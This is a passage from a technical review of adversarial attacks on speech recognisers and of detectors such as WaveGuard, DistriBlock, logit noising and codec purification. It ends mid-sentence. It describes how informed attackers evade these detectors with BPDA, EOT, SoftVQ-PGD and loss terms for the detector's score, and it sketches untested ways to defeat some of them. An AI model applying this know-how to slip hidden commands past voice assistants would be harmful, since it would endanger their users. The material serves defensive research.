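Olivier and colleagues suggest that an attack with a precise target transfers only if the two models share many features. A five-word target is one of about 10²⁶ possibilities if the vocabulary has 170,000 words. They tried the easier target of adding the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript, and this transferred in 18% of cases on average across five small recognisers without self-supervised learning. They also made an image-recognition attack harder by specifying the model's top few guesses in order instead of only the first. The transfer rate fell from over 30% to near 10%, the level of chance,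 although the attack still worked more than 95% of the time on the model it was made for.

Transcribing speech requires only some of the information in the sound, so two recognisers trained only to transcribe may rely on different parts of it. Predicting hidden audio requires much more of that information, which should lead different networks to learn more of the same features. This would also explain why the multiplication used for digit sequences fails here, because if two models share most of their features, success on one word makes success on the next more likely. This is still a hypothesis, because Olivier and colleagues did not measure how many features the models share.

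### Combining recognisers of different designs

One recording may fool dissimilar models if its perturbation is robust enough. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the failures in the 2020 survey came from perturbations that fitted DeepSpeech too closely. It cites CommanderSong, which added random noise during optimisation and produced examples for Kaldi that also fooled the Chinese service iFlytek. The researchers added the same kind of noise to their own attack and tested the results on Microsoft's speech service. They checked the service's five best transcripts, a lenient test because a device would act only on the first.

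In *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo, three recognisers with quite different designs. Their gradients differ greatly in size, so the largest would dominate a plain sum. One version of the attack follows the gradient of a single recogniser, picked at random at each step. Another adds the three gradients but gives less weight to the larger ones. Both also add noise and dropout.

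They made 20 recordings with each version, hiding one of four commands in a four-second piece of music, and played them to commercial services whose weights they did not have:

| Service | Random choice of gradient | Weighted sum of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| iFlytek | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Baidu | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Average | 13.7 of 20 | 11.7 of 20 |

Carlini–Wagner examples worked on services like these about two times in 20, and examples from the Lingvo attack about one time in 20. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between very different recognisers, at least when a short command is hidden in music.

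It is less clear that combining recognisers was the reason. In an earlier test in the same paper, Guo and colleagues attacked Kaldi alone with dropout and got 13, 12 and 11 successes out of 20 on the three services, which is about as good as the combined attack. The tests are not quite comparable, because the Kaldi test used a single command, "turn off the light", and the researchers queried the service repeatedly during optimisation, counting a success if any version of the recording worked. The result still fits the view that robustness matters more than the number of models, since the attack on Kaldi succeeded at most twice in 20 without noise or dropout.

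A detector compares transcripts of the same recording, so what matters is how many recordings fooled every service. Guo and colleagues count the recordings that fooled each service separately. Their three counts for the random version mean that anywhere from one to 12 recordings could have fooled all three services.

Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) say in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* that most existing audio adversarial examples are made on individual models and therefore transfer poorly to others.

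### Recognisers that share a base model

Many companies no longer train a recogniser from scratch. They fine-tune a public model such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the result private. Two products that look independent may therefore be built on the same public model, which an attacker can download.

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could use a public speech recogniser to fool a private model fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned four public models, two of them versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech from Common Voice. The attacker computed an untargeted perturbation using only the public model, without querying the private one. The perturbation contained at most about a five-hundredth of the recording's energy. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the researchers report that the weakness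 persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

Their defence changes the fine-tuning. It minimises

ℓ(f_t(x), y) + λ₁ · ℓ(f_t(x + δ), y) + λ₂ · (1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

where f_t is the private recogniser, y is the correct text, h_t and h_b are the internal representations in the private and public models, and d is the number of values in the representation. The first term keeps the recogniser accurate on clean speech, and the second teaches it to transcribe attacked speech correctly. The third pulls its representation of the attacked recording towards the public model's representation of the clean one. Half of the time, on average, δ comes from an attack on the public model. Otherwise it comes from an attack that starts with the public model's gradient and gradually shifts to the private model's.

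| Fine-tuning | WER on clean speech | WER under the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Standard adversarial training computes its perturbations on the private model as it changes, so it is meant to protect against every direction of attack. TransferBreaker protects mainly against the directions that work on the public model, and it reduces accuracy on clean speech less.

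Nafez and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence, applies the same procedure to the public model with their own data, and attacks the resulting copy. Across six cases (three models, each in Polish and Portuguese), WER under this attack was between 37.2% and 48.9%. The average WER was about 16% on clean speech, 24% under the attack from the public model and 43% under the informed attack. The defence therefore helps, but an informed attacker can restore much of the attack's effect without using the private model.

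These attacks only aim to cause errors, so they do not show that two recognisers built from the same base model would both output the attacker's chosen sentence. Experiments on wav2vec 2.0 come closer to showing this. When two versions shared the same pretrained network and differed only in how much transcribed speech they were trained on, targeted attacks on one had a character-level success rate of 43% to 81% on the other. A defender who compares two such recognisers gets much less protection than their number suggests. Hardening one of them with TransferBreaker might make the pair more useful for detection, but Nafez and colleagues did not test this.

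### How far the analogy with software holds

Multiversion programming has a similar problem, since separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both should fail on 0.01% of inputs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

Programs written by separate teams can fail together more often than predicted, even without copying, if some inputs are harder than others. For example, if 10% of inputs are hard and each of two programs independently fails on a tenth of those and no others, each program fails on 1% of all inputs. Both fail on 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% predicted by treating their failures as independent across all inputs.

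Like these programs, speech recognisers share a task and often training data. A noisy clip or an unusual accent can be hard for all of them. They may well make differently worded mistakes on such clips, so a detector that compares transcripts would raise many of its false alarms on the same users. Features shared through pretraining are also a common weakness of the kind that separate development was supposed to prevent.

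However, the analogy understates the danger from an attacker. Knight and Leveson's result concerns how often failures coincide, but an attacker needs only one recording that makes the recognisers fail together, and can use gradients to search for it. Such a recording could exist even if the recognisers' errors on ordinary speech were independent.

In another respect, the analogy makes detection look worse than it is, because a detector misses a shared failure only if the wrong transcripts agree. Two recognisers are very unlikely to return the same wrong sentence by chance. If they both return "open the front door" when nobody said it, the attacker has either optimised against both or exploited features they share.

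### What an attack on the detector would need

None of these studies attacked MVP-EARS or a similar detector. Zeng and colleagues did consider adaptive attacks, and argued that if a detector compares final transcripts instead of the networks' internal scores, an attacker can evade it only by making the transcripts similar. They thought this would be difficult because adversarial examples did not transfer between recognisers.

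For recognisers with public weights, minimising the summed loss is a direct way to make their transcripts similar. DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 would be the obvious pair to test first.

The attacker wouldn't need the two recognisers' transcripts to match exactly. Suppose the target recogniser returns "a sight for sore eyes" and the auxiliary returns "a sight for sore ice". One word in five is wrong, but 18 characters match in the same order, out of 21 in the first transcript and 20 in the second. Comparing plain letters gives a Jaro similarity of 0.92, and the bonus for the shared beginning raises the Jaro–Winkler score to 0.95. The detector's thresholds with a single auxiliary were between 0.82 and 0.88. With thresholds that low, the 87% to 88% word-level success on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT could often be enough. A defender using those two recognisers could set a stricter threshold, since both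 have a word error rate of about 2% on clean LibriSpeech.

Google's and Amazon's recognisers are harder to include because their weights are secret, so the attacker would have to rely on transfer or repeated queries. Guo and colleagues list one query-based attack, Occam, with a reported 20 successes out of 20 on services from Alibaba, iFlytek and Microsoft, although its developers had not released code or recordings. Occam attacks one service at a time. To fool a detector with several closed auxiliaries, the same recording would have to fool all of them, and the published success rates do not show how much harder that is.

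For a defender, how the auxiliary recogniser was trained matters more than its brand or size. In Olivier and colleagues' experiments, HuBERT XLarge transcribed most of the attacker's words even though the attack had never used it, while recognisers trained without self-supervised learning transcribed almost none. An auxiliary trained without self-supervised learning would therefore have exposed the attack, unless the attacker had its weights and added its loss to the sum that the attack minimised.

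## Can altering the audio or reading the recogniser's confidence expose an attack?

Altering the audio and reading the recogniser's confidence each expose nearly all targeted attacks by someone who doesn't know about the defence, and neither needs a second recogniser. Informed attackers have defeated most of the methods that researchers have tested against them. To do so, they have to make the perturbation louder, by anywhere from about 1 dB to about 30 dB.

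The methods all assume that an adversarial transcript is less stable than a normal one. Carlini–Wagner examples only just produce the attacker's chosen transcript, so a small change to the audio can break them. A recogniser trained on many voices and recording conditions can usually still transcribe ordinary speech correctly after a small change.

Rajaratnam and Kalita's noise flooding (2018) measures this instability directly. It adds random noise until the output changes, and treats a recording as suspicious if little noise is needed. When Pizarro and colleagues ran it on their seven recognisers, its average AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.896, below that of the temporal-dependency check. Noise flooding is also slow, because the recogniser has to process each recording several times.

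### Rounding, smoothing and downsampling

Before turning to the temporal-dependency check, Yang and colleagues tried to remove the perturbation with simple signal processing. They tested three main transformations:

- Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of q, usually 256.
- Local smoothing replaces each sample with the median or average of a window of seven samples centred on it. If the window holds 100, 104, 99, 180, 101, 103 and 98, the median is 101, so the spike of 180 disappears.
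- Downsampling keeps 8,000 of the 16,000 samples a second and then estimates the missing ones. This removes all sound above 4,000 Hz.

All three defences worked well against the genetic attack on one-second commands. The attack's success rate fell from 84% without a defence to 3.2% with downsampling, 2.7% with median smoothing and 2.1% with quantisation. Quantisation also restored the correct command in 63.8% of cases and lowered accuracy on clean commands only from 89.2% to 89.0%.

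This test was easy for quantisation because the researchers had limited the perturbation to 5 units per sample. When samples are rounded to multiples of 256, a change of 5 units alters the result only if the sample lies within 5 units of the midpoint between two multiples. If samples are spread evenly, about 4% of them do, so rounding removes nearly all of the perturbation.

Whole sentences were harder to repair. Quantisation cut the word error rate (WER) of Carlini–Wagner examples, measured against what the speaker said, to 28% of its previous value on LibriSpeech but only to 74% on Common Voice. It also raised the WER on clean audio, by a factor of 1.13 on LibriSpeech and 1.56 on Common Voice.

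Yang and colleagues then adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to each transformation. Downsampling and average smoothing are differentiable, so the gradient passes through them. For the median, the attack sends the gradient to whichever sample was the median. For quantisation, it builds the perturbation out of multiples of q:

minimise ‖qδ‖² + c · ℓ(x + qδ, t)

If δ is a whole number, rounding x + qδ gives the rounded x plus qδ, so the perturbation survives intact. These were the results on 50 recordings from each collection:

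| Transformation | Adaptive success, LibriSpeech | Adaptive success, Common Voice | Relative loudness, LibriSpeech | Relative loudness, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | – | – | −36.1 dB | −35.7 dB |
| Downsampling | 92% | 90% | −21.4 dB | −20.9 dB |
| Quantisation, q = 256 | 98% | 100% | −11.0 dB | −9.5 dB |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | −23.6 dB | −23.4 dB |

The attack nearly always succeeded, but it needed louder perturbations. Yang and colleagues say people would not notice the increase needed to beat quantisation. That is hard to believe, because at −11 dB the perturbation's peak is more than a quarter of the recording's.

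The large distortion probably came from the attack rather than from quantisation itself. A perturbation made of multiples of 256 shifts every sample it alters by at least 256, but a sample just below a midpoint needs only a tiny change to round up to the next multiple. An attack that uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) can find those tiny changes. A later BPDA attack defeated a much coarser quantisation, with only 64 levels, at a distortion of −36.7 dB.

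### WaveGuard

That later attack comes from the evaluation of WaveGuard, the detector that Hussain and colleagues published in 2021. WaveGuard transcribes the recording x and a transformed copy g(x), and raises an alarm if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where C is the recogniser, CER is the character error rate and t is a threshold. The transformation doesn't have to recover what the speaker said, which is where the earlier repairs fell short. It only has to disturb the attacker's text enough for the two transcripts to differ.

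Hussain and colleagues tested five transformations:

1. Quantisation stores each sample in 6 bits, which allows 64 levels, and converts it back.
2. Downsampling reduces the recording to 6,000 samples a second, then interpolates back to 16,000.
3. Filtering finds the average frequency of the sound in each frame, weighted by strength, and takes the median over all frames. It then turns down everything above 1.5 times that frequency or below a tenth of it.
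4. Mel extraction and inversion reduces the recording to its strength in 80 mel bands and rebuilds a waveform from those numbers. The extraction step discards phase, the position of each frequency component in its cycle, so the inversion has to estimate it.
5. Linear predictive coding (LPC) is a speech-compression method based on a model of the human vocal tract.

LPC predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

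x(n) = Σ_{k=1}^{p} a_k · x(n − k) + e(n)

The coefficients a_k describe the shape of the vocal tract, and the remainder e(n) represents the sound source, such as the vocal cords. For each 25-millisecond window, the software chooses the coefficients that minimise the average of e(n)². WaveGuard uses 20 coefficients, so each window of 400 samples is reduced to 20 numbers that mostly carry the phonetic content. WaveGuard then discards the original e(n) and rebuilds the speech from the coefficients and random noise.

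The test used 100 Common Voice clips and four attacks: the Carlini–Wagner attack, the inaudible and robust attacks of Qin and colleagues, and a universal attack, which computes one perturbation that garbles almost any recording it is added to. None of them took WaveGuard into account. The AUCs were:

| Transformation | Carlini–Wagner | Inaudible | Robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
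| Quantisation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The universal attack was the hardest to detect because it only distorts the original words, so it has no unrelated target text that altering the audio could destroy. Robust examples sometimes survived quantisation almost intact. One with the target "hey google cancel my medical appointment" was transcribed as "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment".

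WaveGuard adds little delay if the system can transcribe both versions at once. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds per clip, while the transformation times ranged from 0.001 seconds for quantisation to 0.78 seconds for LPC.

### The adaptive attack on WaveGuard

Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked, adding the CTC loss on g(x) to the loss on x. The attack ran for 5,000 steps. Whenever the transcripts of x and g(x) both matched the target exactly, it lowered the limit on the perturbation's largest sample by 20%.

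For quantisation and filtering, the attack used BPDA with the identity function as the approximation. This did not work for mel inversion or LPC, because the identity approximates g(x) well only if g(x) is close to x sample by sample, and both transformations produce a quite different waveform even when the words stay the same. The researchers therefore wrote differentiable versions of mel inversion and LPC for the backward pass. They did the same for downsampling, where the identity had led to very loud perturbations. They also gave the attacker the exact random noise that the LPC defence would use.

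The limit and mean peak below are in units of the 16-bit scale. The success columns show how often the recogniser returned the exact target text.

| Transformation | Starting limit | Mean peak | Relative loudness | Success on x | Success on g(x) | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
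| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |

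Filtering is useless against this attacker, who can evade it by making the perturbation about 1 dB louder. Evading quantisation takes an increase of 9 dB, and evading downsampling takes 13 dB. Breaking LPC or mel inversion took an increase of about 29 or 30 dB. The perturbation then peaked at about a seventh or a sixth of the recording's level, which anyone would hear.

Hussain and colleagues explain the difference by what each transformation keeps. Filtering, quantisation and downsampling preserve much of the waveform, and a perturbation can survive in what remains. Mel bands and LPC coefficients keep mainly the information that people use to understand speech, so a perturbation has to change that information to survive, which makes it audible. The researchers found that mel inversion damages even perturbations aimed at the mel features that DeepSpeech computes, because the inversion has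 to estimate both strength and phase, and the errors change the features of the rebuilt audio.

This attack needed the 30 dB, but a better one might need less. With a limit of 500, the attack on mel inversion produced the exact target on the unaltered recording in only 34 of 100 cases, whereas the attack on the same recogniser without a defence succeeded every time, at a mean peak of 81. The optimiser evidently had difficulty satisfying both loss terms. The AUC of 0.97 also counts the other 66 recordings as attacks, even though they did not produce the attacker's exact command.

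Unlike Qin and colleagues' attack, this one also did not hide the perturbation behind louder sounds, so peak loudness may overstate how noticeable an attack on mel inversion has to be.

WaveGuard has since become a standard defence to test new attacks against. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) presents a black-box attack that uses frequency masking and aims to evade WaveGuard, chosen because it was faster and more effective than the temporal-dependency check and could also detect untargeted attacks.

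### Neural audio codecs

If rebuilding speech from a compact description makes attacks harder, a description learned from data might work better than mel bands or LPC. Neural audio codecs are networks that learn to compress sound into such a description. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) used three of them, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, for purification. The codec compresses and rebuilds each recording, and the recogniser transcribes only the rebuilt version.

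These codecs rely on residual vector quantisation. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a first codebook replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Each later codebook does the same with the remainder left by the one before. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the value is 7.3 and the first codebook holds 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook holds −2, 0 and 2, it contributes 2, and the decoder receives 5 + 2 = 7. A codec with few codebooks loses detail from the speech, but adding many can preserve the perturbation as well.

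Prescott and colleagues used only untargeted attacks against the base sizes of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, on LibriSpeech. Under an ordinary attack that ignored the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks seemed to work best. The codecs also did much better than MP3 and Opus, two conventional compression formats, at similar or higher bitrates. With MP3 or Opus, wav2vec 2.0 made more errors than it did under attack with no defence.

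The researchers then tried an informed attack that combined expectation over transformation (EOT) with BPDA, using the identity function as the BPDA approximation. The table compares the WER under the two attacks. The informed attack could use a perturbation five times as large as the other attack's.

| Defence | Whisper, ordinary attack, −60 dB | Whisper, BPDA and EOT, −46 dB | wav2vec 2.0, ordinary attack, −60 dB | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA and EOT, −46 dB |
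|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | – | 10.1% | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 17.5% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

On Whisper, the codecs appear to resist the informed attacker better than the ignorant one, even though the informed attacker had more room. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that such a result usually means the adaptive attack is badly built. Prescott and colleagues checked and found that the attack had barely raised the loss. The attack treated the codec as the identity function, which ignores how the codec picks codebook entries, so the gradient was a poor guide.

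They replaced it with an attack called SoftVQ-PGD. While it optimises, each codebook returns a weighted average of its entries e_j instead of the nearest one, where r is the vector to be replaced:

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_i exp(−‖r − e_i‖² / τ)

In the example above, with τ = 1, the entries 5 and 10 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the average is 5.6. If the value rises from 7.3 to 7.4, the average rises to 6.3, so the optimiser now has a direction to follow. The attack gradually lowers τ to 0.1, where the average almost equals the nearest entry. The researchers always test the finished recording on the real codec.

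SoftVQ-PGD caused far more errors than either of the other attacks when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. The apparent best number of codebooks largely disappeared, because in most cases the WER levelled off or fell as codebooks were added, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. A defender who had used the ordinary attack to choose the number of codebooks would have relied on a pattern that generally did not hold against SoftVQ-PGD.

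SoftVQ-PGD could be made stronger by tuning the schedule for τ to each codec, since the researchers used the same schedule throughout. They also left targeted attacks, which make a recogniser return a particular sentence, for future work. These are harder to carry out through a codec than attacks that only make the recogniser fail, so the results do not show how well a codec would protect a voice assistant.

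### Adding noise to the recogniser's scores

A defender who runs the recogniser can look for instability without altering the audio. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each symbol in each frame. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) compared the logits of 50 clean recordings and 50 adversarial ones on DeepSpeech. In the adversarial recordings, the top symbol's logit was typically about 4 to 6 higher than the next, while in clean speech the gap varied more and was often larger, up to about 10.

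Park and colleagues suggest that in an adversarial frame the recogniser scores the attacker's letter highest and the letter actually spoken close behind, because the recording still has to sound like the original. The gap is probably also small because the attack keeps making the perturbation quieter as long as the recogniser still outputs the target text, even if the attacker's letter leads by only a little.

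One detector adds random Gaussian noise to every logit, decodes the result, and measures the character error rate (CER) between the new transcript and the original. It repeats this four times and raises an alarm if the average CER is above 60%. The noise has a standard deviation of 3, so the difference between two noisy logits has a standard deviation of about 4.2. If one logit exceeds another by 5, the noise reverses their order about 12% of the time. If the gap is 10, this happens less than 1% of the time. In one example, the noise changed "is advers" in an adversarial transcript to "iesi hiayof vverse", but only changed "fresh nell" in a clean transcript to "fresh gnell".

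The method takes little compute because the network runs once and only the decoder runs more than once. But it needs the logits, which commercial services seldom provide, whereas WaveGuard can work with text alone.

Park and colleagues compared it with three other detectors, and included attacks designed to work through a loudspeaker. For those, they played each recording and captured it with a phone half a metre away. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed:

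| Attack | Random filters | Temporal-dependency check, cut at 1/2 | Added reverberation | Logit noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (500 recordings) | 0% | 14.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Taori and colleagues (500) | 0.4% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Yakura and Sakuma, through the air (500) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Metamorph, through the air (16) | 100% | 68.8% | 43.8% | 6.3% |

Logit noising flagged at most 0.6% of the clean recordings in any of these tests. The loudspeaker attacks used perturbations optimised to survive echoes and background noise, which also made them survive filters and cuts, although they weren't designed to evade a detector. This supports the suspicion that the temporal-dependency check works partly because ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Logit noising still detected the loudspeaker attacks, perhaps because an attack can become robust to room acoustics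 without gaining a large lead in every frame.

None of these tests used an attacker who knew about the defence. Park and colleagues left adaptive attacks for future work and predicted that they would be difficult, because controlling the top logit and the logits competing with it at the same time would take a lot of computation. It may take less than they expected. The defence adds noise after the network, so an attacker using EOT could compute the logits once per step, add many draws of noise, and average the CTC loss over them. Each extra draw would require only another CTC calculation. The attacker could also penalise every frame in which the target letter leads by less than some margin. Either change would probably make the perturbation louder, but nobody has measured by how much.

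### DistriBlock

DistriBlock, the detector of Pizarro and colleagues, reads the probabilities themselves and adds no noise. It assumes that an attack leaves the recogniser less certain. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for frame t is

H(p_t) = −Σ_i p_t(i) · log p_t(i)

where p_t(i) is the probability of symbol i. With only two possible symbols, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give an entropy of 0.10, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. Däubener and colleagues had used average entropy to detect attacks on a digit recogniser in 2020.

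DistriBlock computes six numbers for each frame: the entropy, the largest, smallest and median probabilities, and two measures of how much the distribution changes from one frame to the next. It then takes the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each number over the whole recording, which gives 24 scores. The simplest detector fits a bell curve to one score on clean speech and flags any recording whose score is improbable under that curve, so it needs no examples of attacks. Other versions take a vote among several such detectors or feed all the scores to a small neural network. The extra computation takes about 20 milliseconds per recording.

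The best single score overall was the median probability, averaged over frames. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. Average entropy did about as well. The median is tiny when the vocabulary has hundreds or thousands of symbols, but it rises when the recogniser spreads its probability more widely, so it may be another measure of uncertainty.

On the seven recognisers that Pizarro and colleagues also used to test the temporal-dependency check, the average AUCs were:

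| Comparison | Noise flooding | Temporal-dependency check | DistriBlock, one score | DistriBlock, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech against Carlini–Wagner | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Noisy speech against Carlini–Wagner | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Clean speech against psychoacoustic attack | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Clean speech against projected gradient descent | 0.796 | 0.743 | 0.866 | 0.796 |
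| Clean speech against genetic attack | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.597 | 0.694 |
| Clean speech against deleted frequencies | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.898 | 0.919 |

With a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of clean recordings, the single-score detector classified 91.6% of recordings correctly in the tests with targeted attacks, compared with 86.7% for the temporal-dependency check. The thresholds were much less useful against the untargeted attacks in the last three rows. To catch at least half of those attacks, the single-score detector had to flag 49% of clean recordings on average.

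### Attacking the confidence score

The scores are differentiable, so an informed attacker can include them in the loss. Pizarro and colleagues used

(1 − α) · ℓ_attack + α · |s̄ − s(x + δ)|

where ℓ_attack is the usual attack loss, s is the detector's score and s̄ is its average on clean speech. They started from adversarial examples that already worked and ran 1,000 more steps with α = 0.3. Against the resulting recordings, the single-score detector was right 45.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The neural network was right 54.1% of the time, and a vote among nine scores 60.5%.

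The perturbations became much louder, with their relative loudness rising from about −43 dB to −13 dB on average across the seven recognisers. Pizarro and colleagues concluded that an attack either fails against DistriBlock or is noisy enough for a second test to catch.

Their own additional experiments weaken the first half of that conclusion. In one variant, the attack raised α by 20% after each success. On the Italian recogniser, this reduced the detector's AUC to 0.466 at −27 dB, compared with −18 dB in the main attack. On the German one, the AUC fell to 0.667 at −34 dB, quieter than the average perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's original experiments. The detector still worked on the English transformer, with an AUC of 0.984. How much noise an attacker must add to evade DistriBlock therefore depends on the recogniser and on how the attack is tuned.

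Another variant of the attack failed almost completely, with the detector's AUCs mostly above 0.95. From the start, it lowered the limit on the perturbation's loudness each time the recording "successfully deceives the system". If this means only that the recogniser returned the target text, the attack was making the perturbation quieter before it had fooled the detector. Tramèr and colleagues suspected much the same mistake in the first adaptive attack on the temporal-dependency check.

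The second test removes frequencies above 7,000 Hz, suppresses background noise, and compares the transcripts before and after, which is WaveGuard's procedure with a different transformation. With the transcripts compared by WER, the test correctly classified 92.4% of a mixture of clean recordings and attacks that had evaded the single-score detector. When noisy speech replaced the clean recordings, the figure was 90.4%.

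Those attacks were optimised to fool DistriBlock, not the filter. An attacker who knew about both tests would add a third term, the CTC loss on the filtered audio. When Hussain and colleagues attacked their own filter this way, the perturbation grew by only 1 dB. Noise suppression may be harder to evade than their filter, particularly for an attack that DistriBlock has already forced to be loud, so the combination could be stronger than either defence alone.

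## How does a class-conditional defence GAN rebuild attacked speech?

A class-conditional defence GAN searches for the closest imitation of an attacked recording that a generator trained on clean speech can produce, and gives that imitation to the recogniser. If the generator has learned to produce only speech, the imitation should keep the words but not the perturbation. WaveGuard's mel inversion also rebuilds the audio from a compact description, but it computes that description directly from the recording, whereas a defence GAN has to find its description by trial and error.

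### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a sample such as an image. The discriminator D receives either a real sample or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

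min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Suppose D gives a real sample a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The sum is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If G improves until D gives both samples 0.5, the sum falls to −1.39. By then the generated samples resemble the real ones so closely that D does no better than chance.

GANs are hard to train. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample instead of covering the full variety of the training data.

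### The original Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a GAN to protect image classifiers. They train the generator on clean images only. When an image x arrives, the defence looks for

z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier in place of x. There is no formula for z*, so the defence starts from a random z and takes L steps of gradient descent. A search can get stuck at a poor solution, so the defence repeats it from R random starting points and keeps the best result.

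To see what the search removes, suppose each sample is a pair of numbers and the generator can only produce pairs of equal numbers, G(z) = (z, z). An attacker adds the perturbation (1, −0.6) to the clean sample (3, 3), which gives (4, 2.4). The closest pair the generator can produce is (3.2, 3.2), so the search removes about three quarters of the perturbation. It would remove none of a perturbation of (1, 1), because the generator can produce (4, 4).

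The number of steps affects how well the defence works. Samangouei and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits with ten starting points. The attacker computed the perturbation on a different classifier and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Search steps | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
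| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

A longer search keeps improving the copy of a clean image, but with an adversarial image, it also starts to copy the perturbation after several hundred steps. The defender doesn't know which images are adversarial, so the same number of steps has to be used for all of them. The number of starting points matters even more. With 100 steps, accuracy under attack rose from 53.3% with one starting point to 94.6% with 20.

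In the researchers' white-box tests on digits, the Carlini–Wagner attack for images cut the accuracy of four undefended classifiers to between 3% and 14%, and the defence raised it to between 92% and 99%. On pictures of clothing, which vary more than digits, accuracy under the transferred attack never rose much above 55%, however many steps the search took. Samangouei and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the perturbation, which makes some pictures hard even for people to recognise. They also warn that a poorly trained generator reduces accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. This is a concern for speech, which varies more than either set of pictures.

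### Turning speech into a picture

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks*, adapted the method to speech recognition. Their defence converts the recording to a spectrogram, searches for a z from which the generator produces a matching spectrogram, and converts that spectrogram back to sound. It works on spectrograms because a raw waveform has so many samples that a GAN trained on it tends to collapse early.

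The researchers compute the spectrogram with a discrete wavelet transform. Like a Fourier transform, this measures how strong each frequency is at each moment, but it compares the sound with short wave pulses instead of endless waves. They use 50-millisecond frames, take the logarithm of the strengths, and resize the result to 128 × 128 values because the next step needs a square matrix.

Resizing can lose detail. If one spectrogram covers a four-second clip, each of its 128 columns represents about 31 milliseconds, whereas DeepSpeech outputs a letter or a blank every 20 milliseconds. A clip twice as long would have half the time resolution. The paper mentions dividing recordings into smaller chunks but does not specify how much audio goes into one spectrogram.

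### Searching by chordal distance

The original Defense-GAN compares images pixel by pixel. Esmaeilpour and colleagues compare spectrograms by their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector without turning it, and a 128 × 128 matrix has 128 of them. If a is an eigenvalue of the generated spectrogram and b is the matching eigenvalue of the input, the chordal distance between them is

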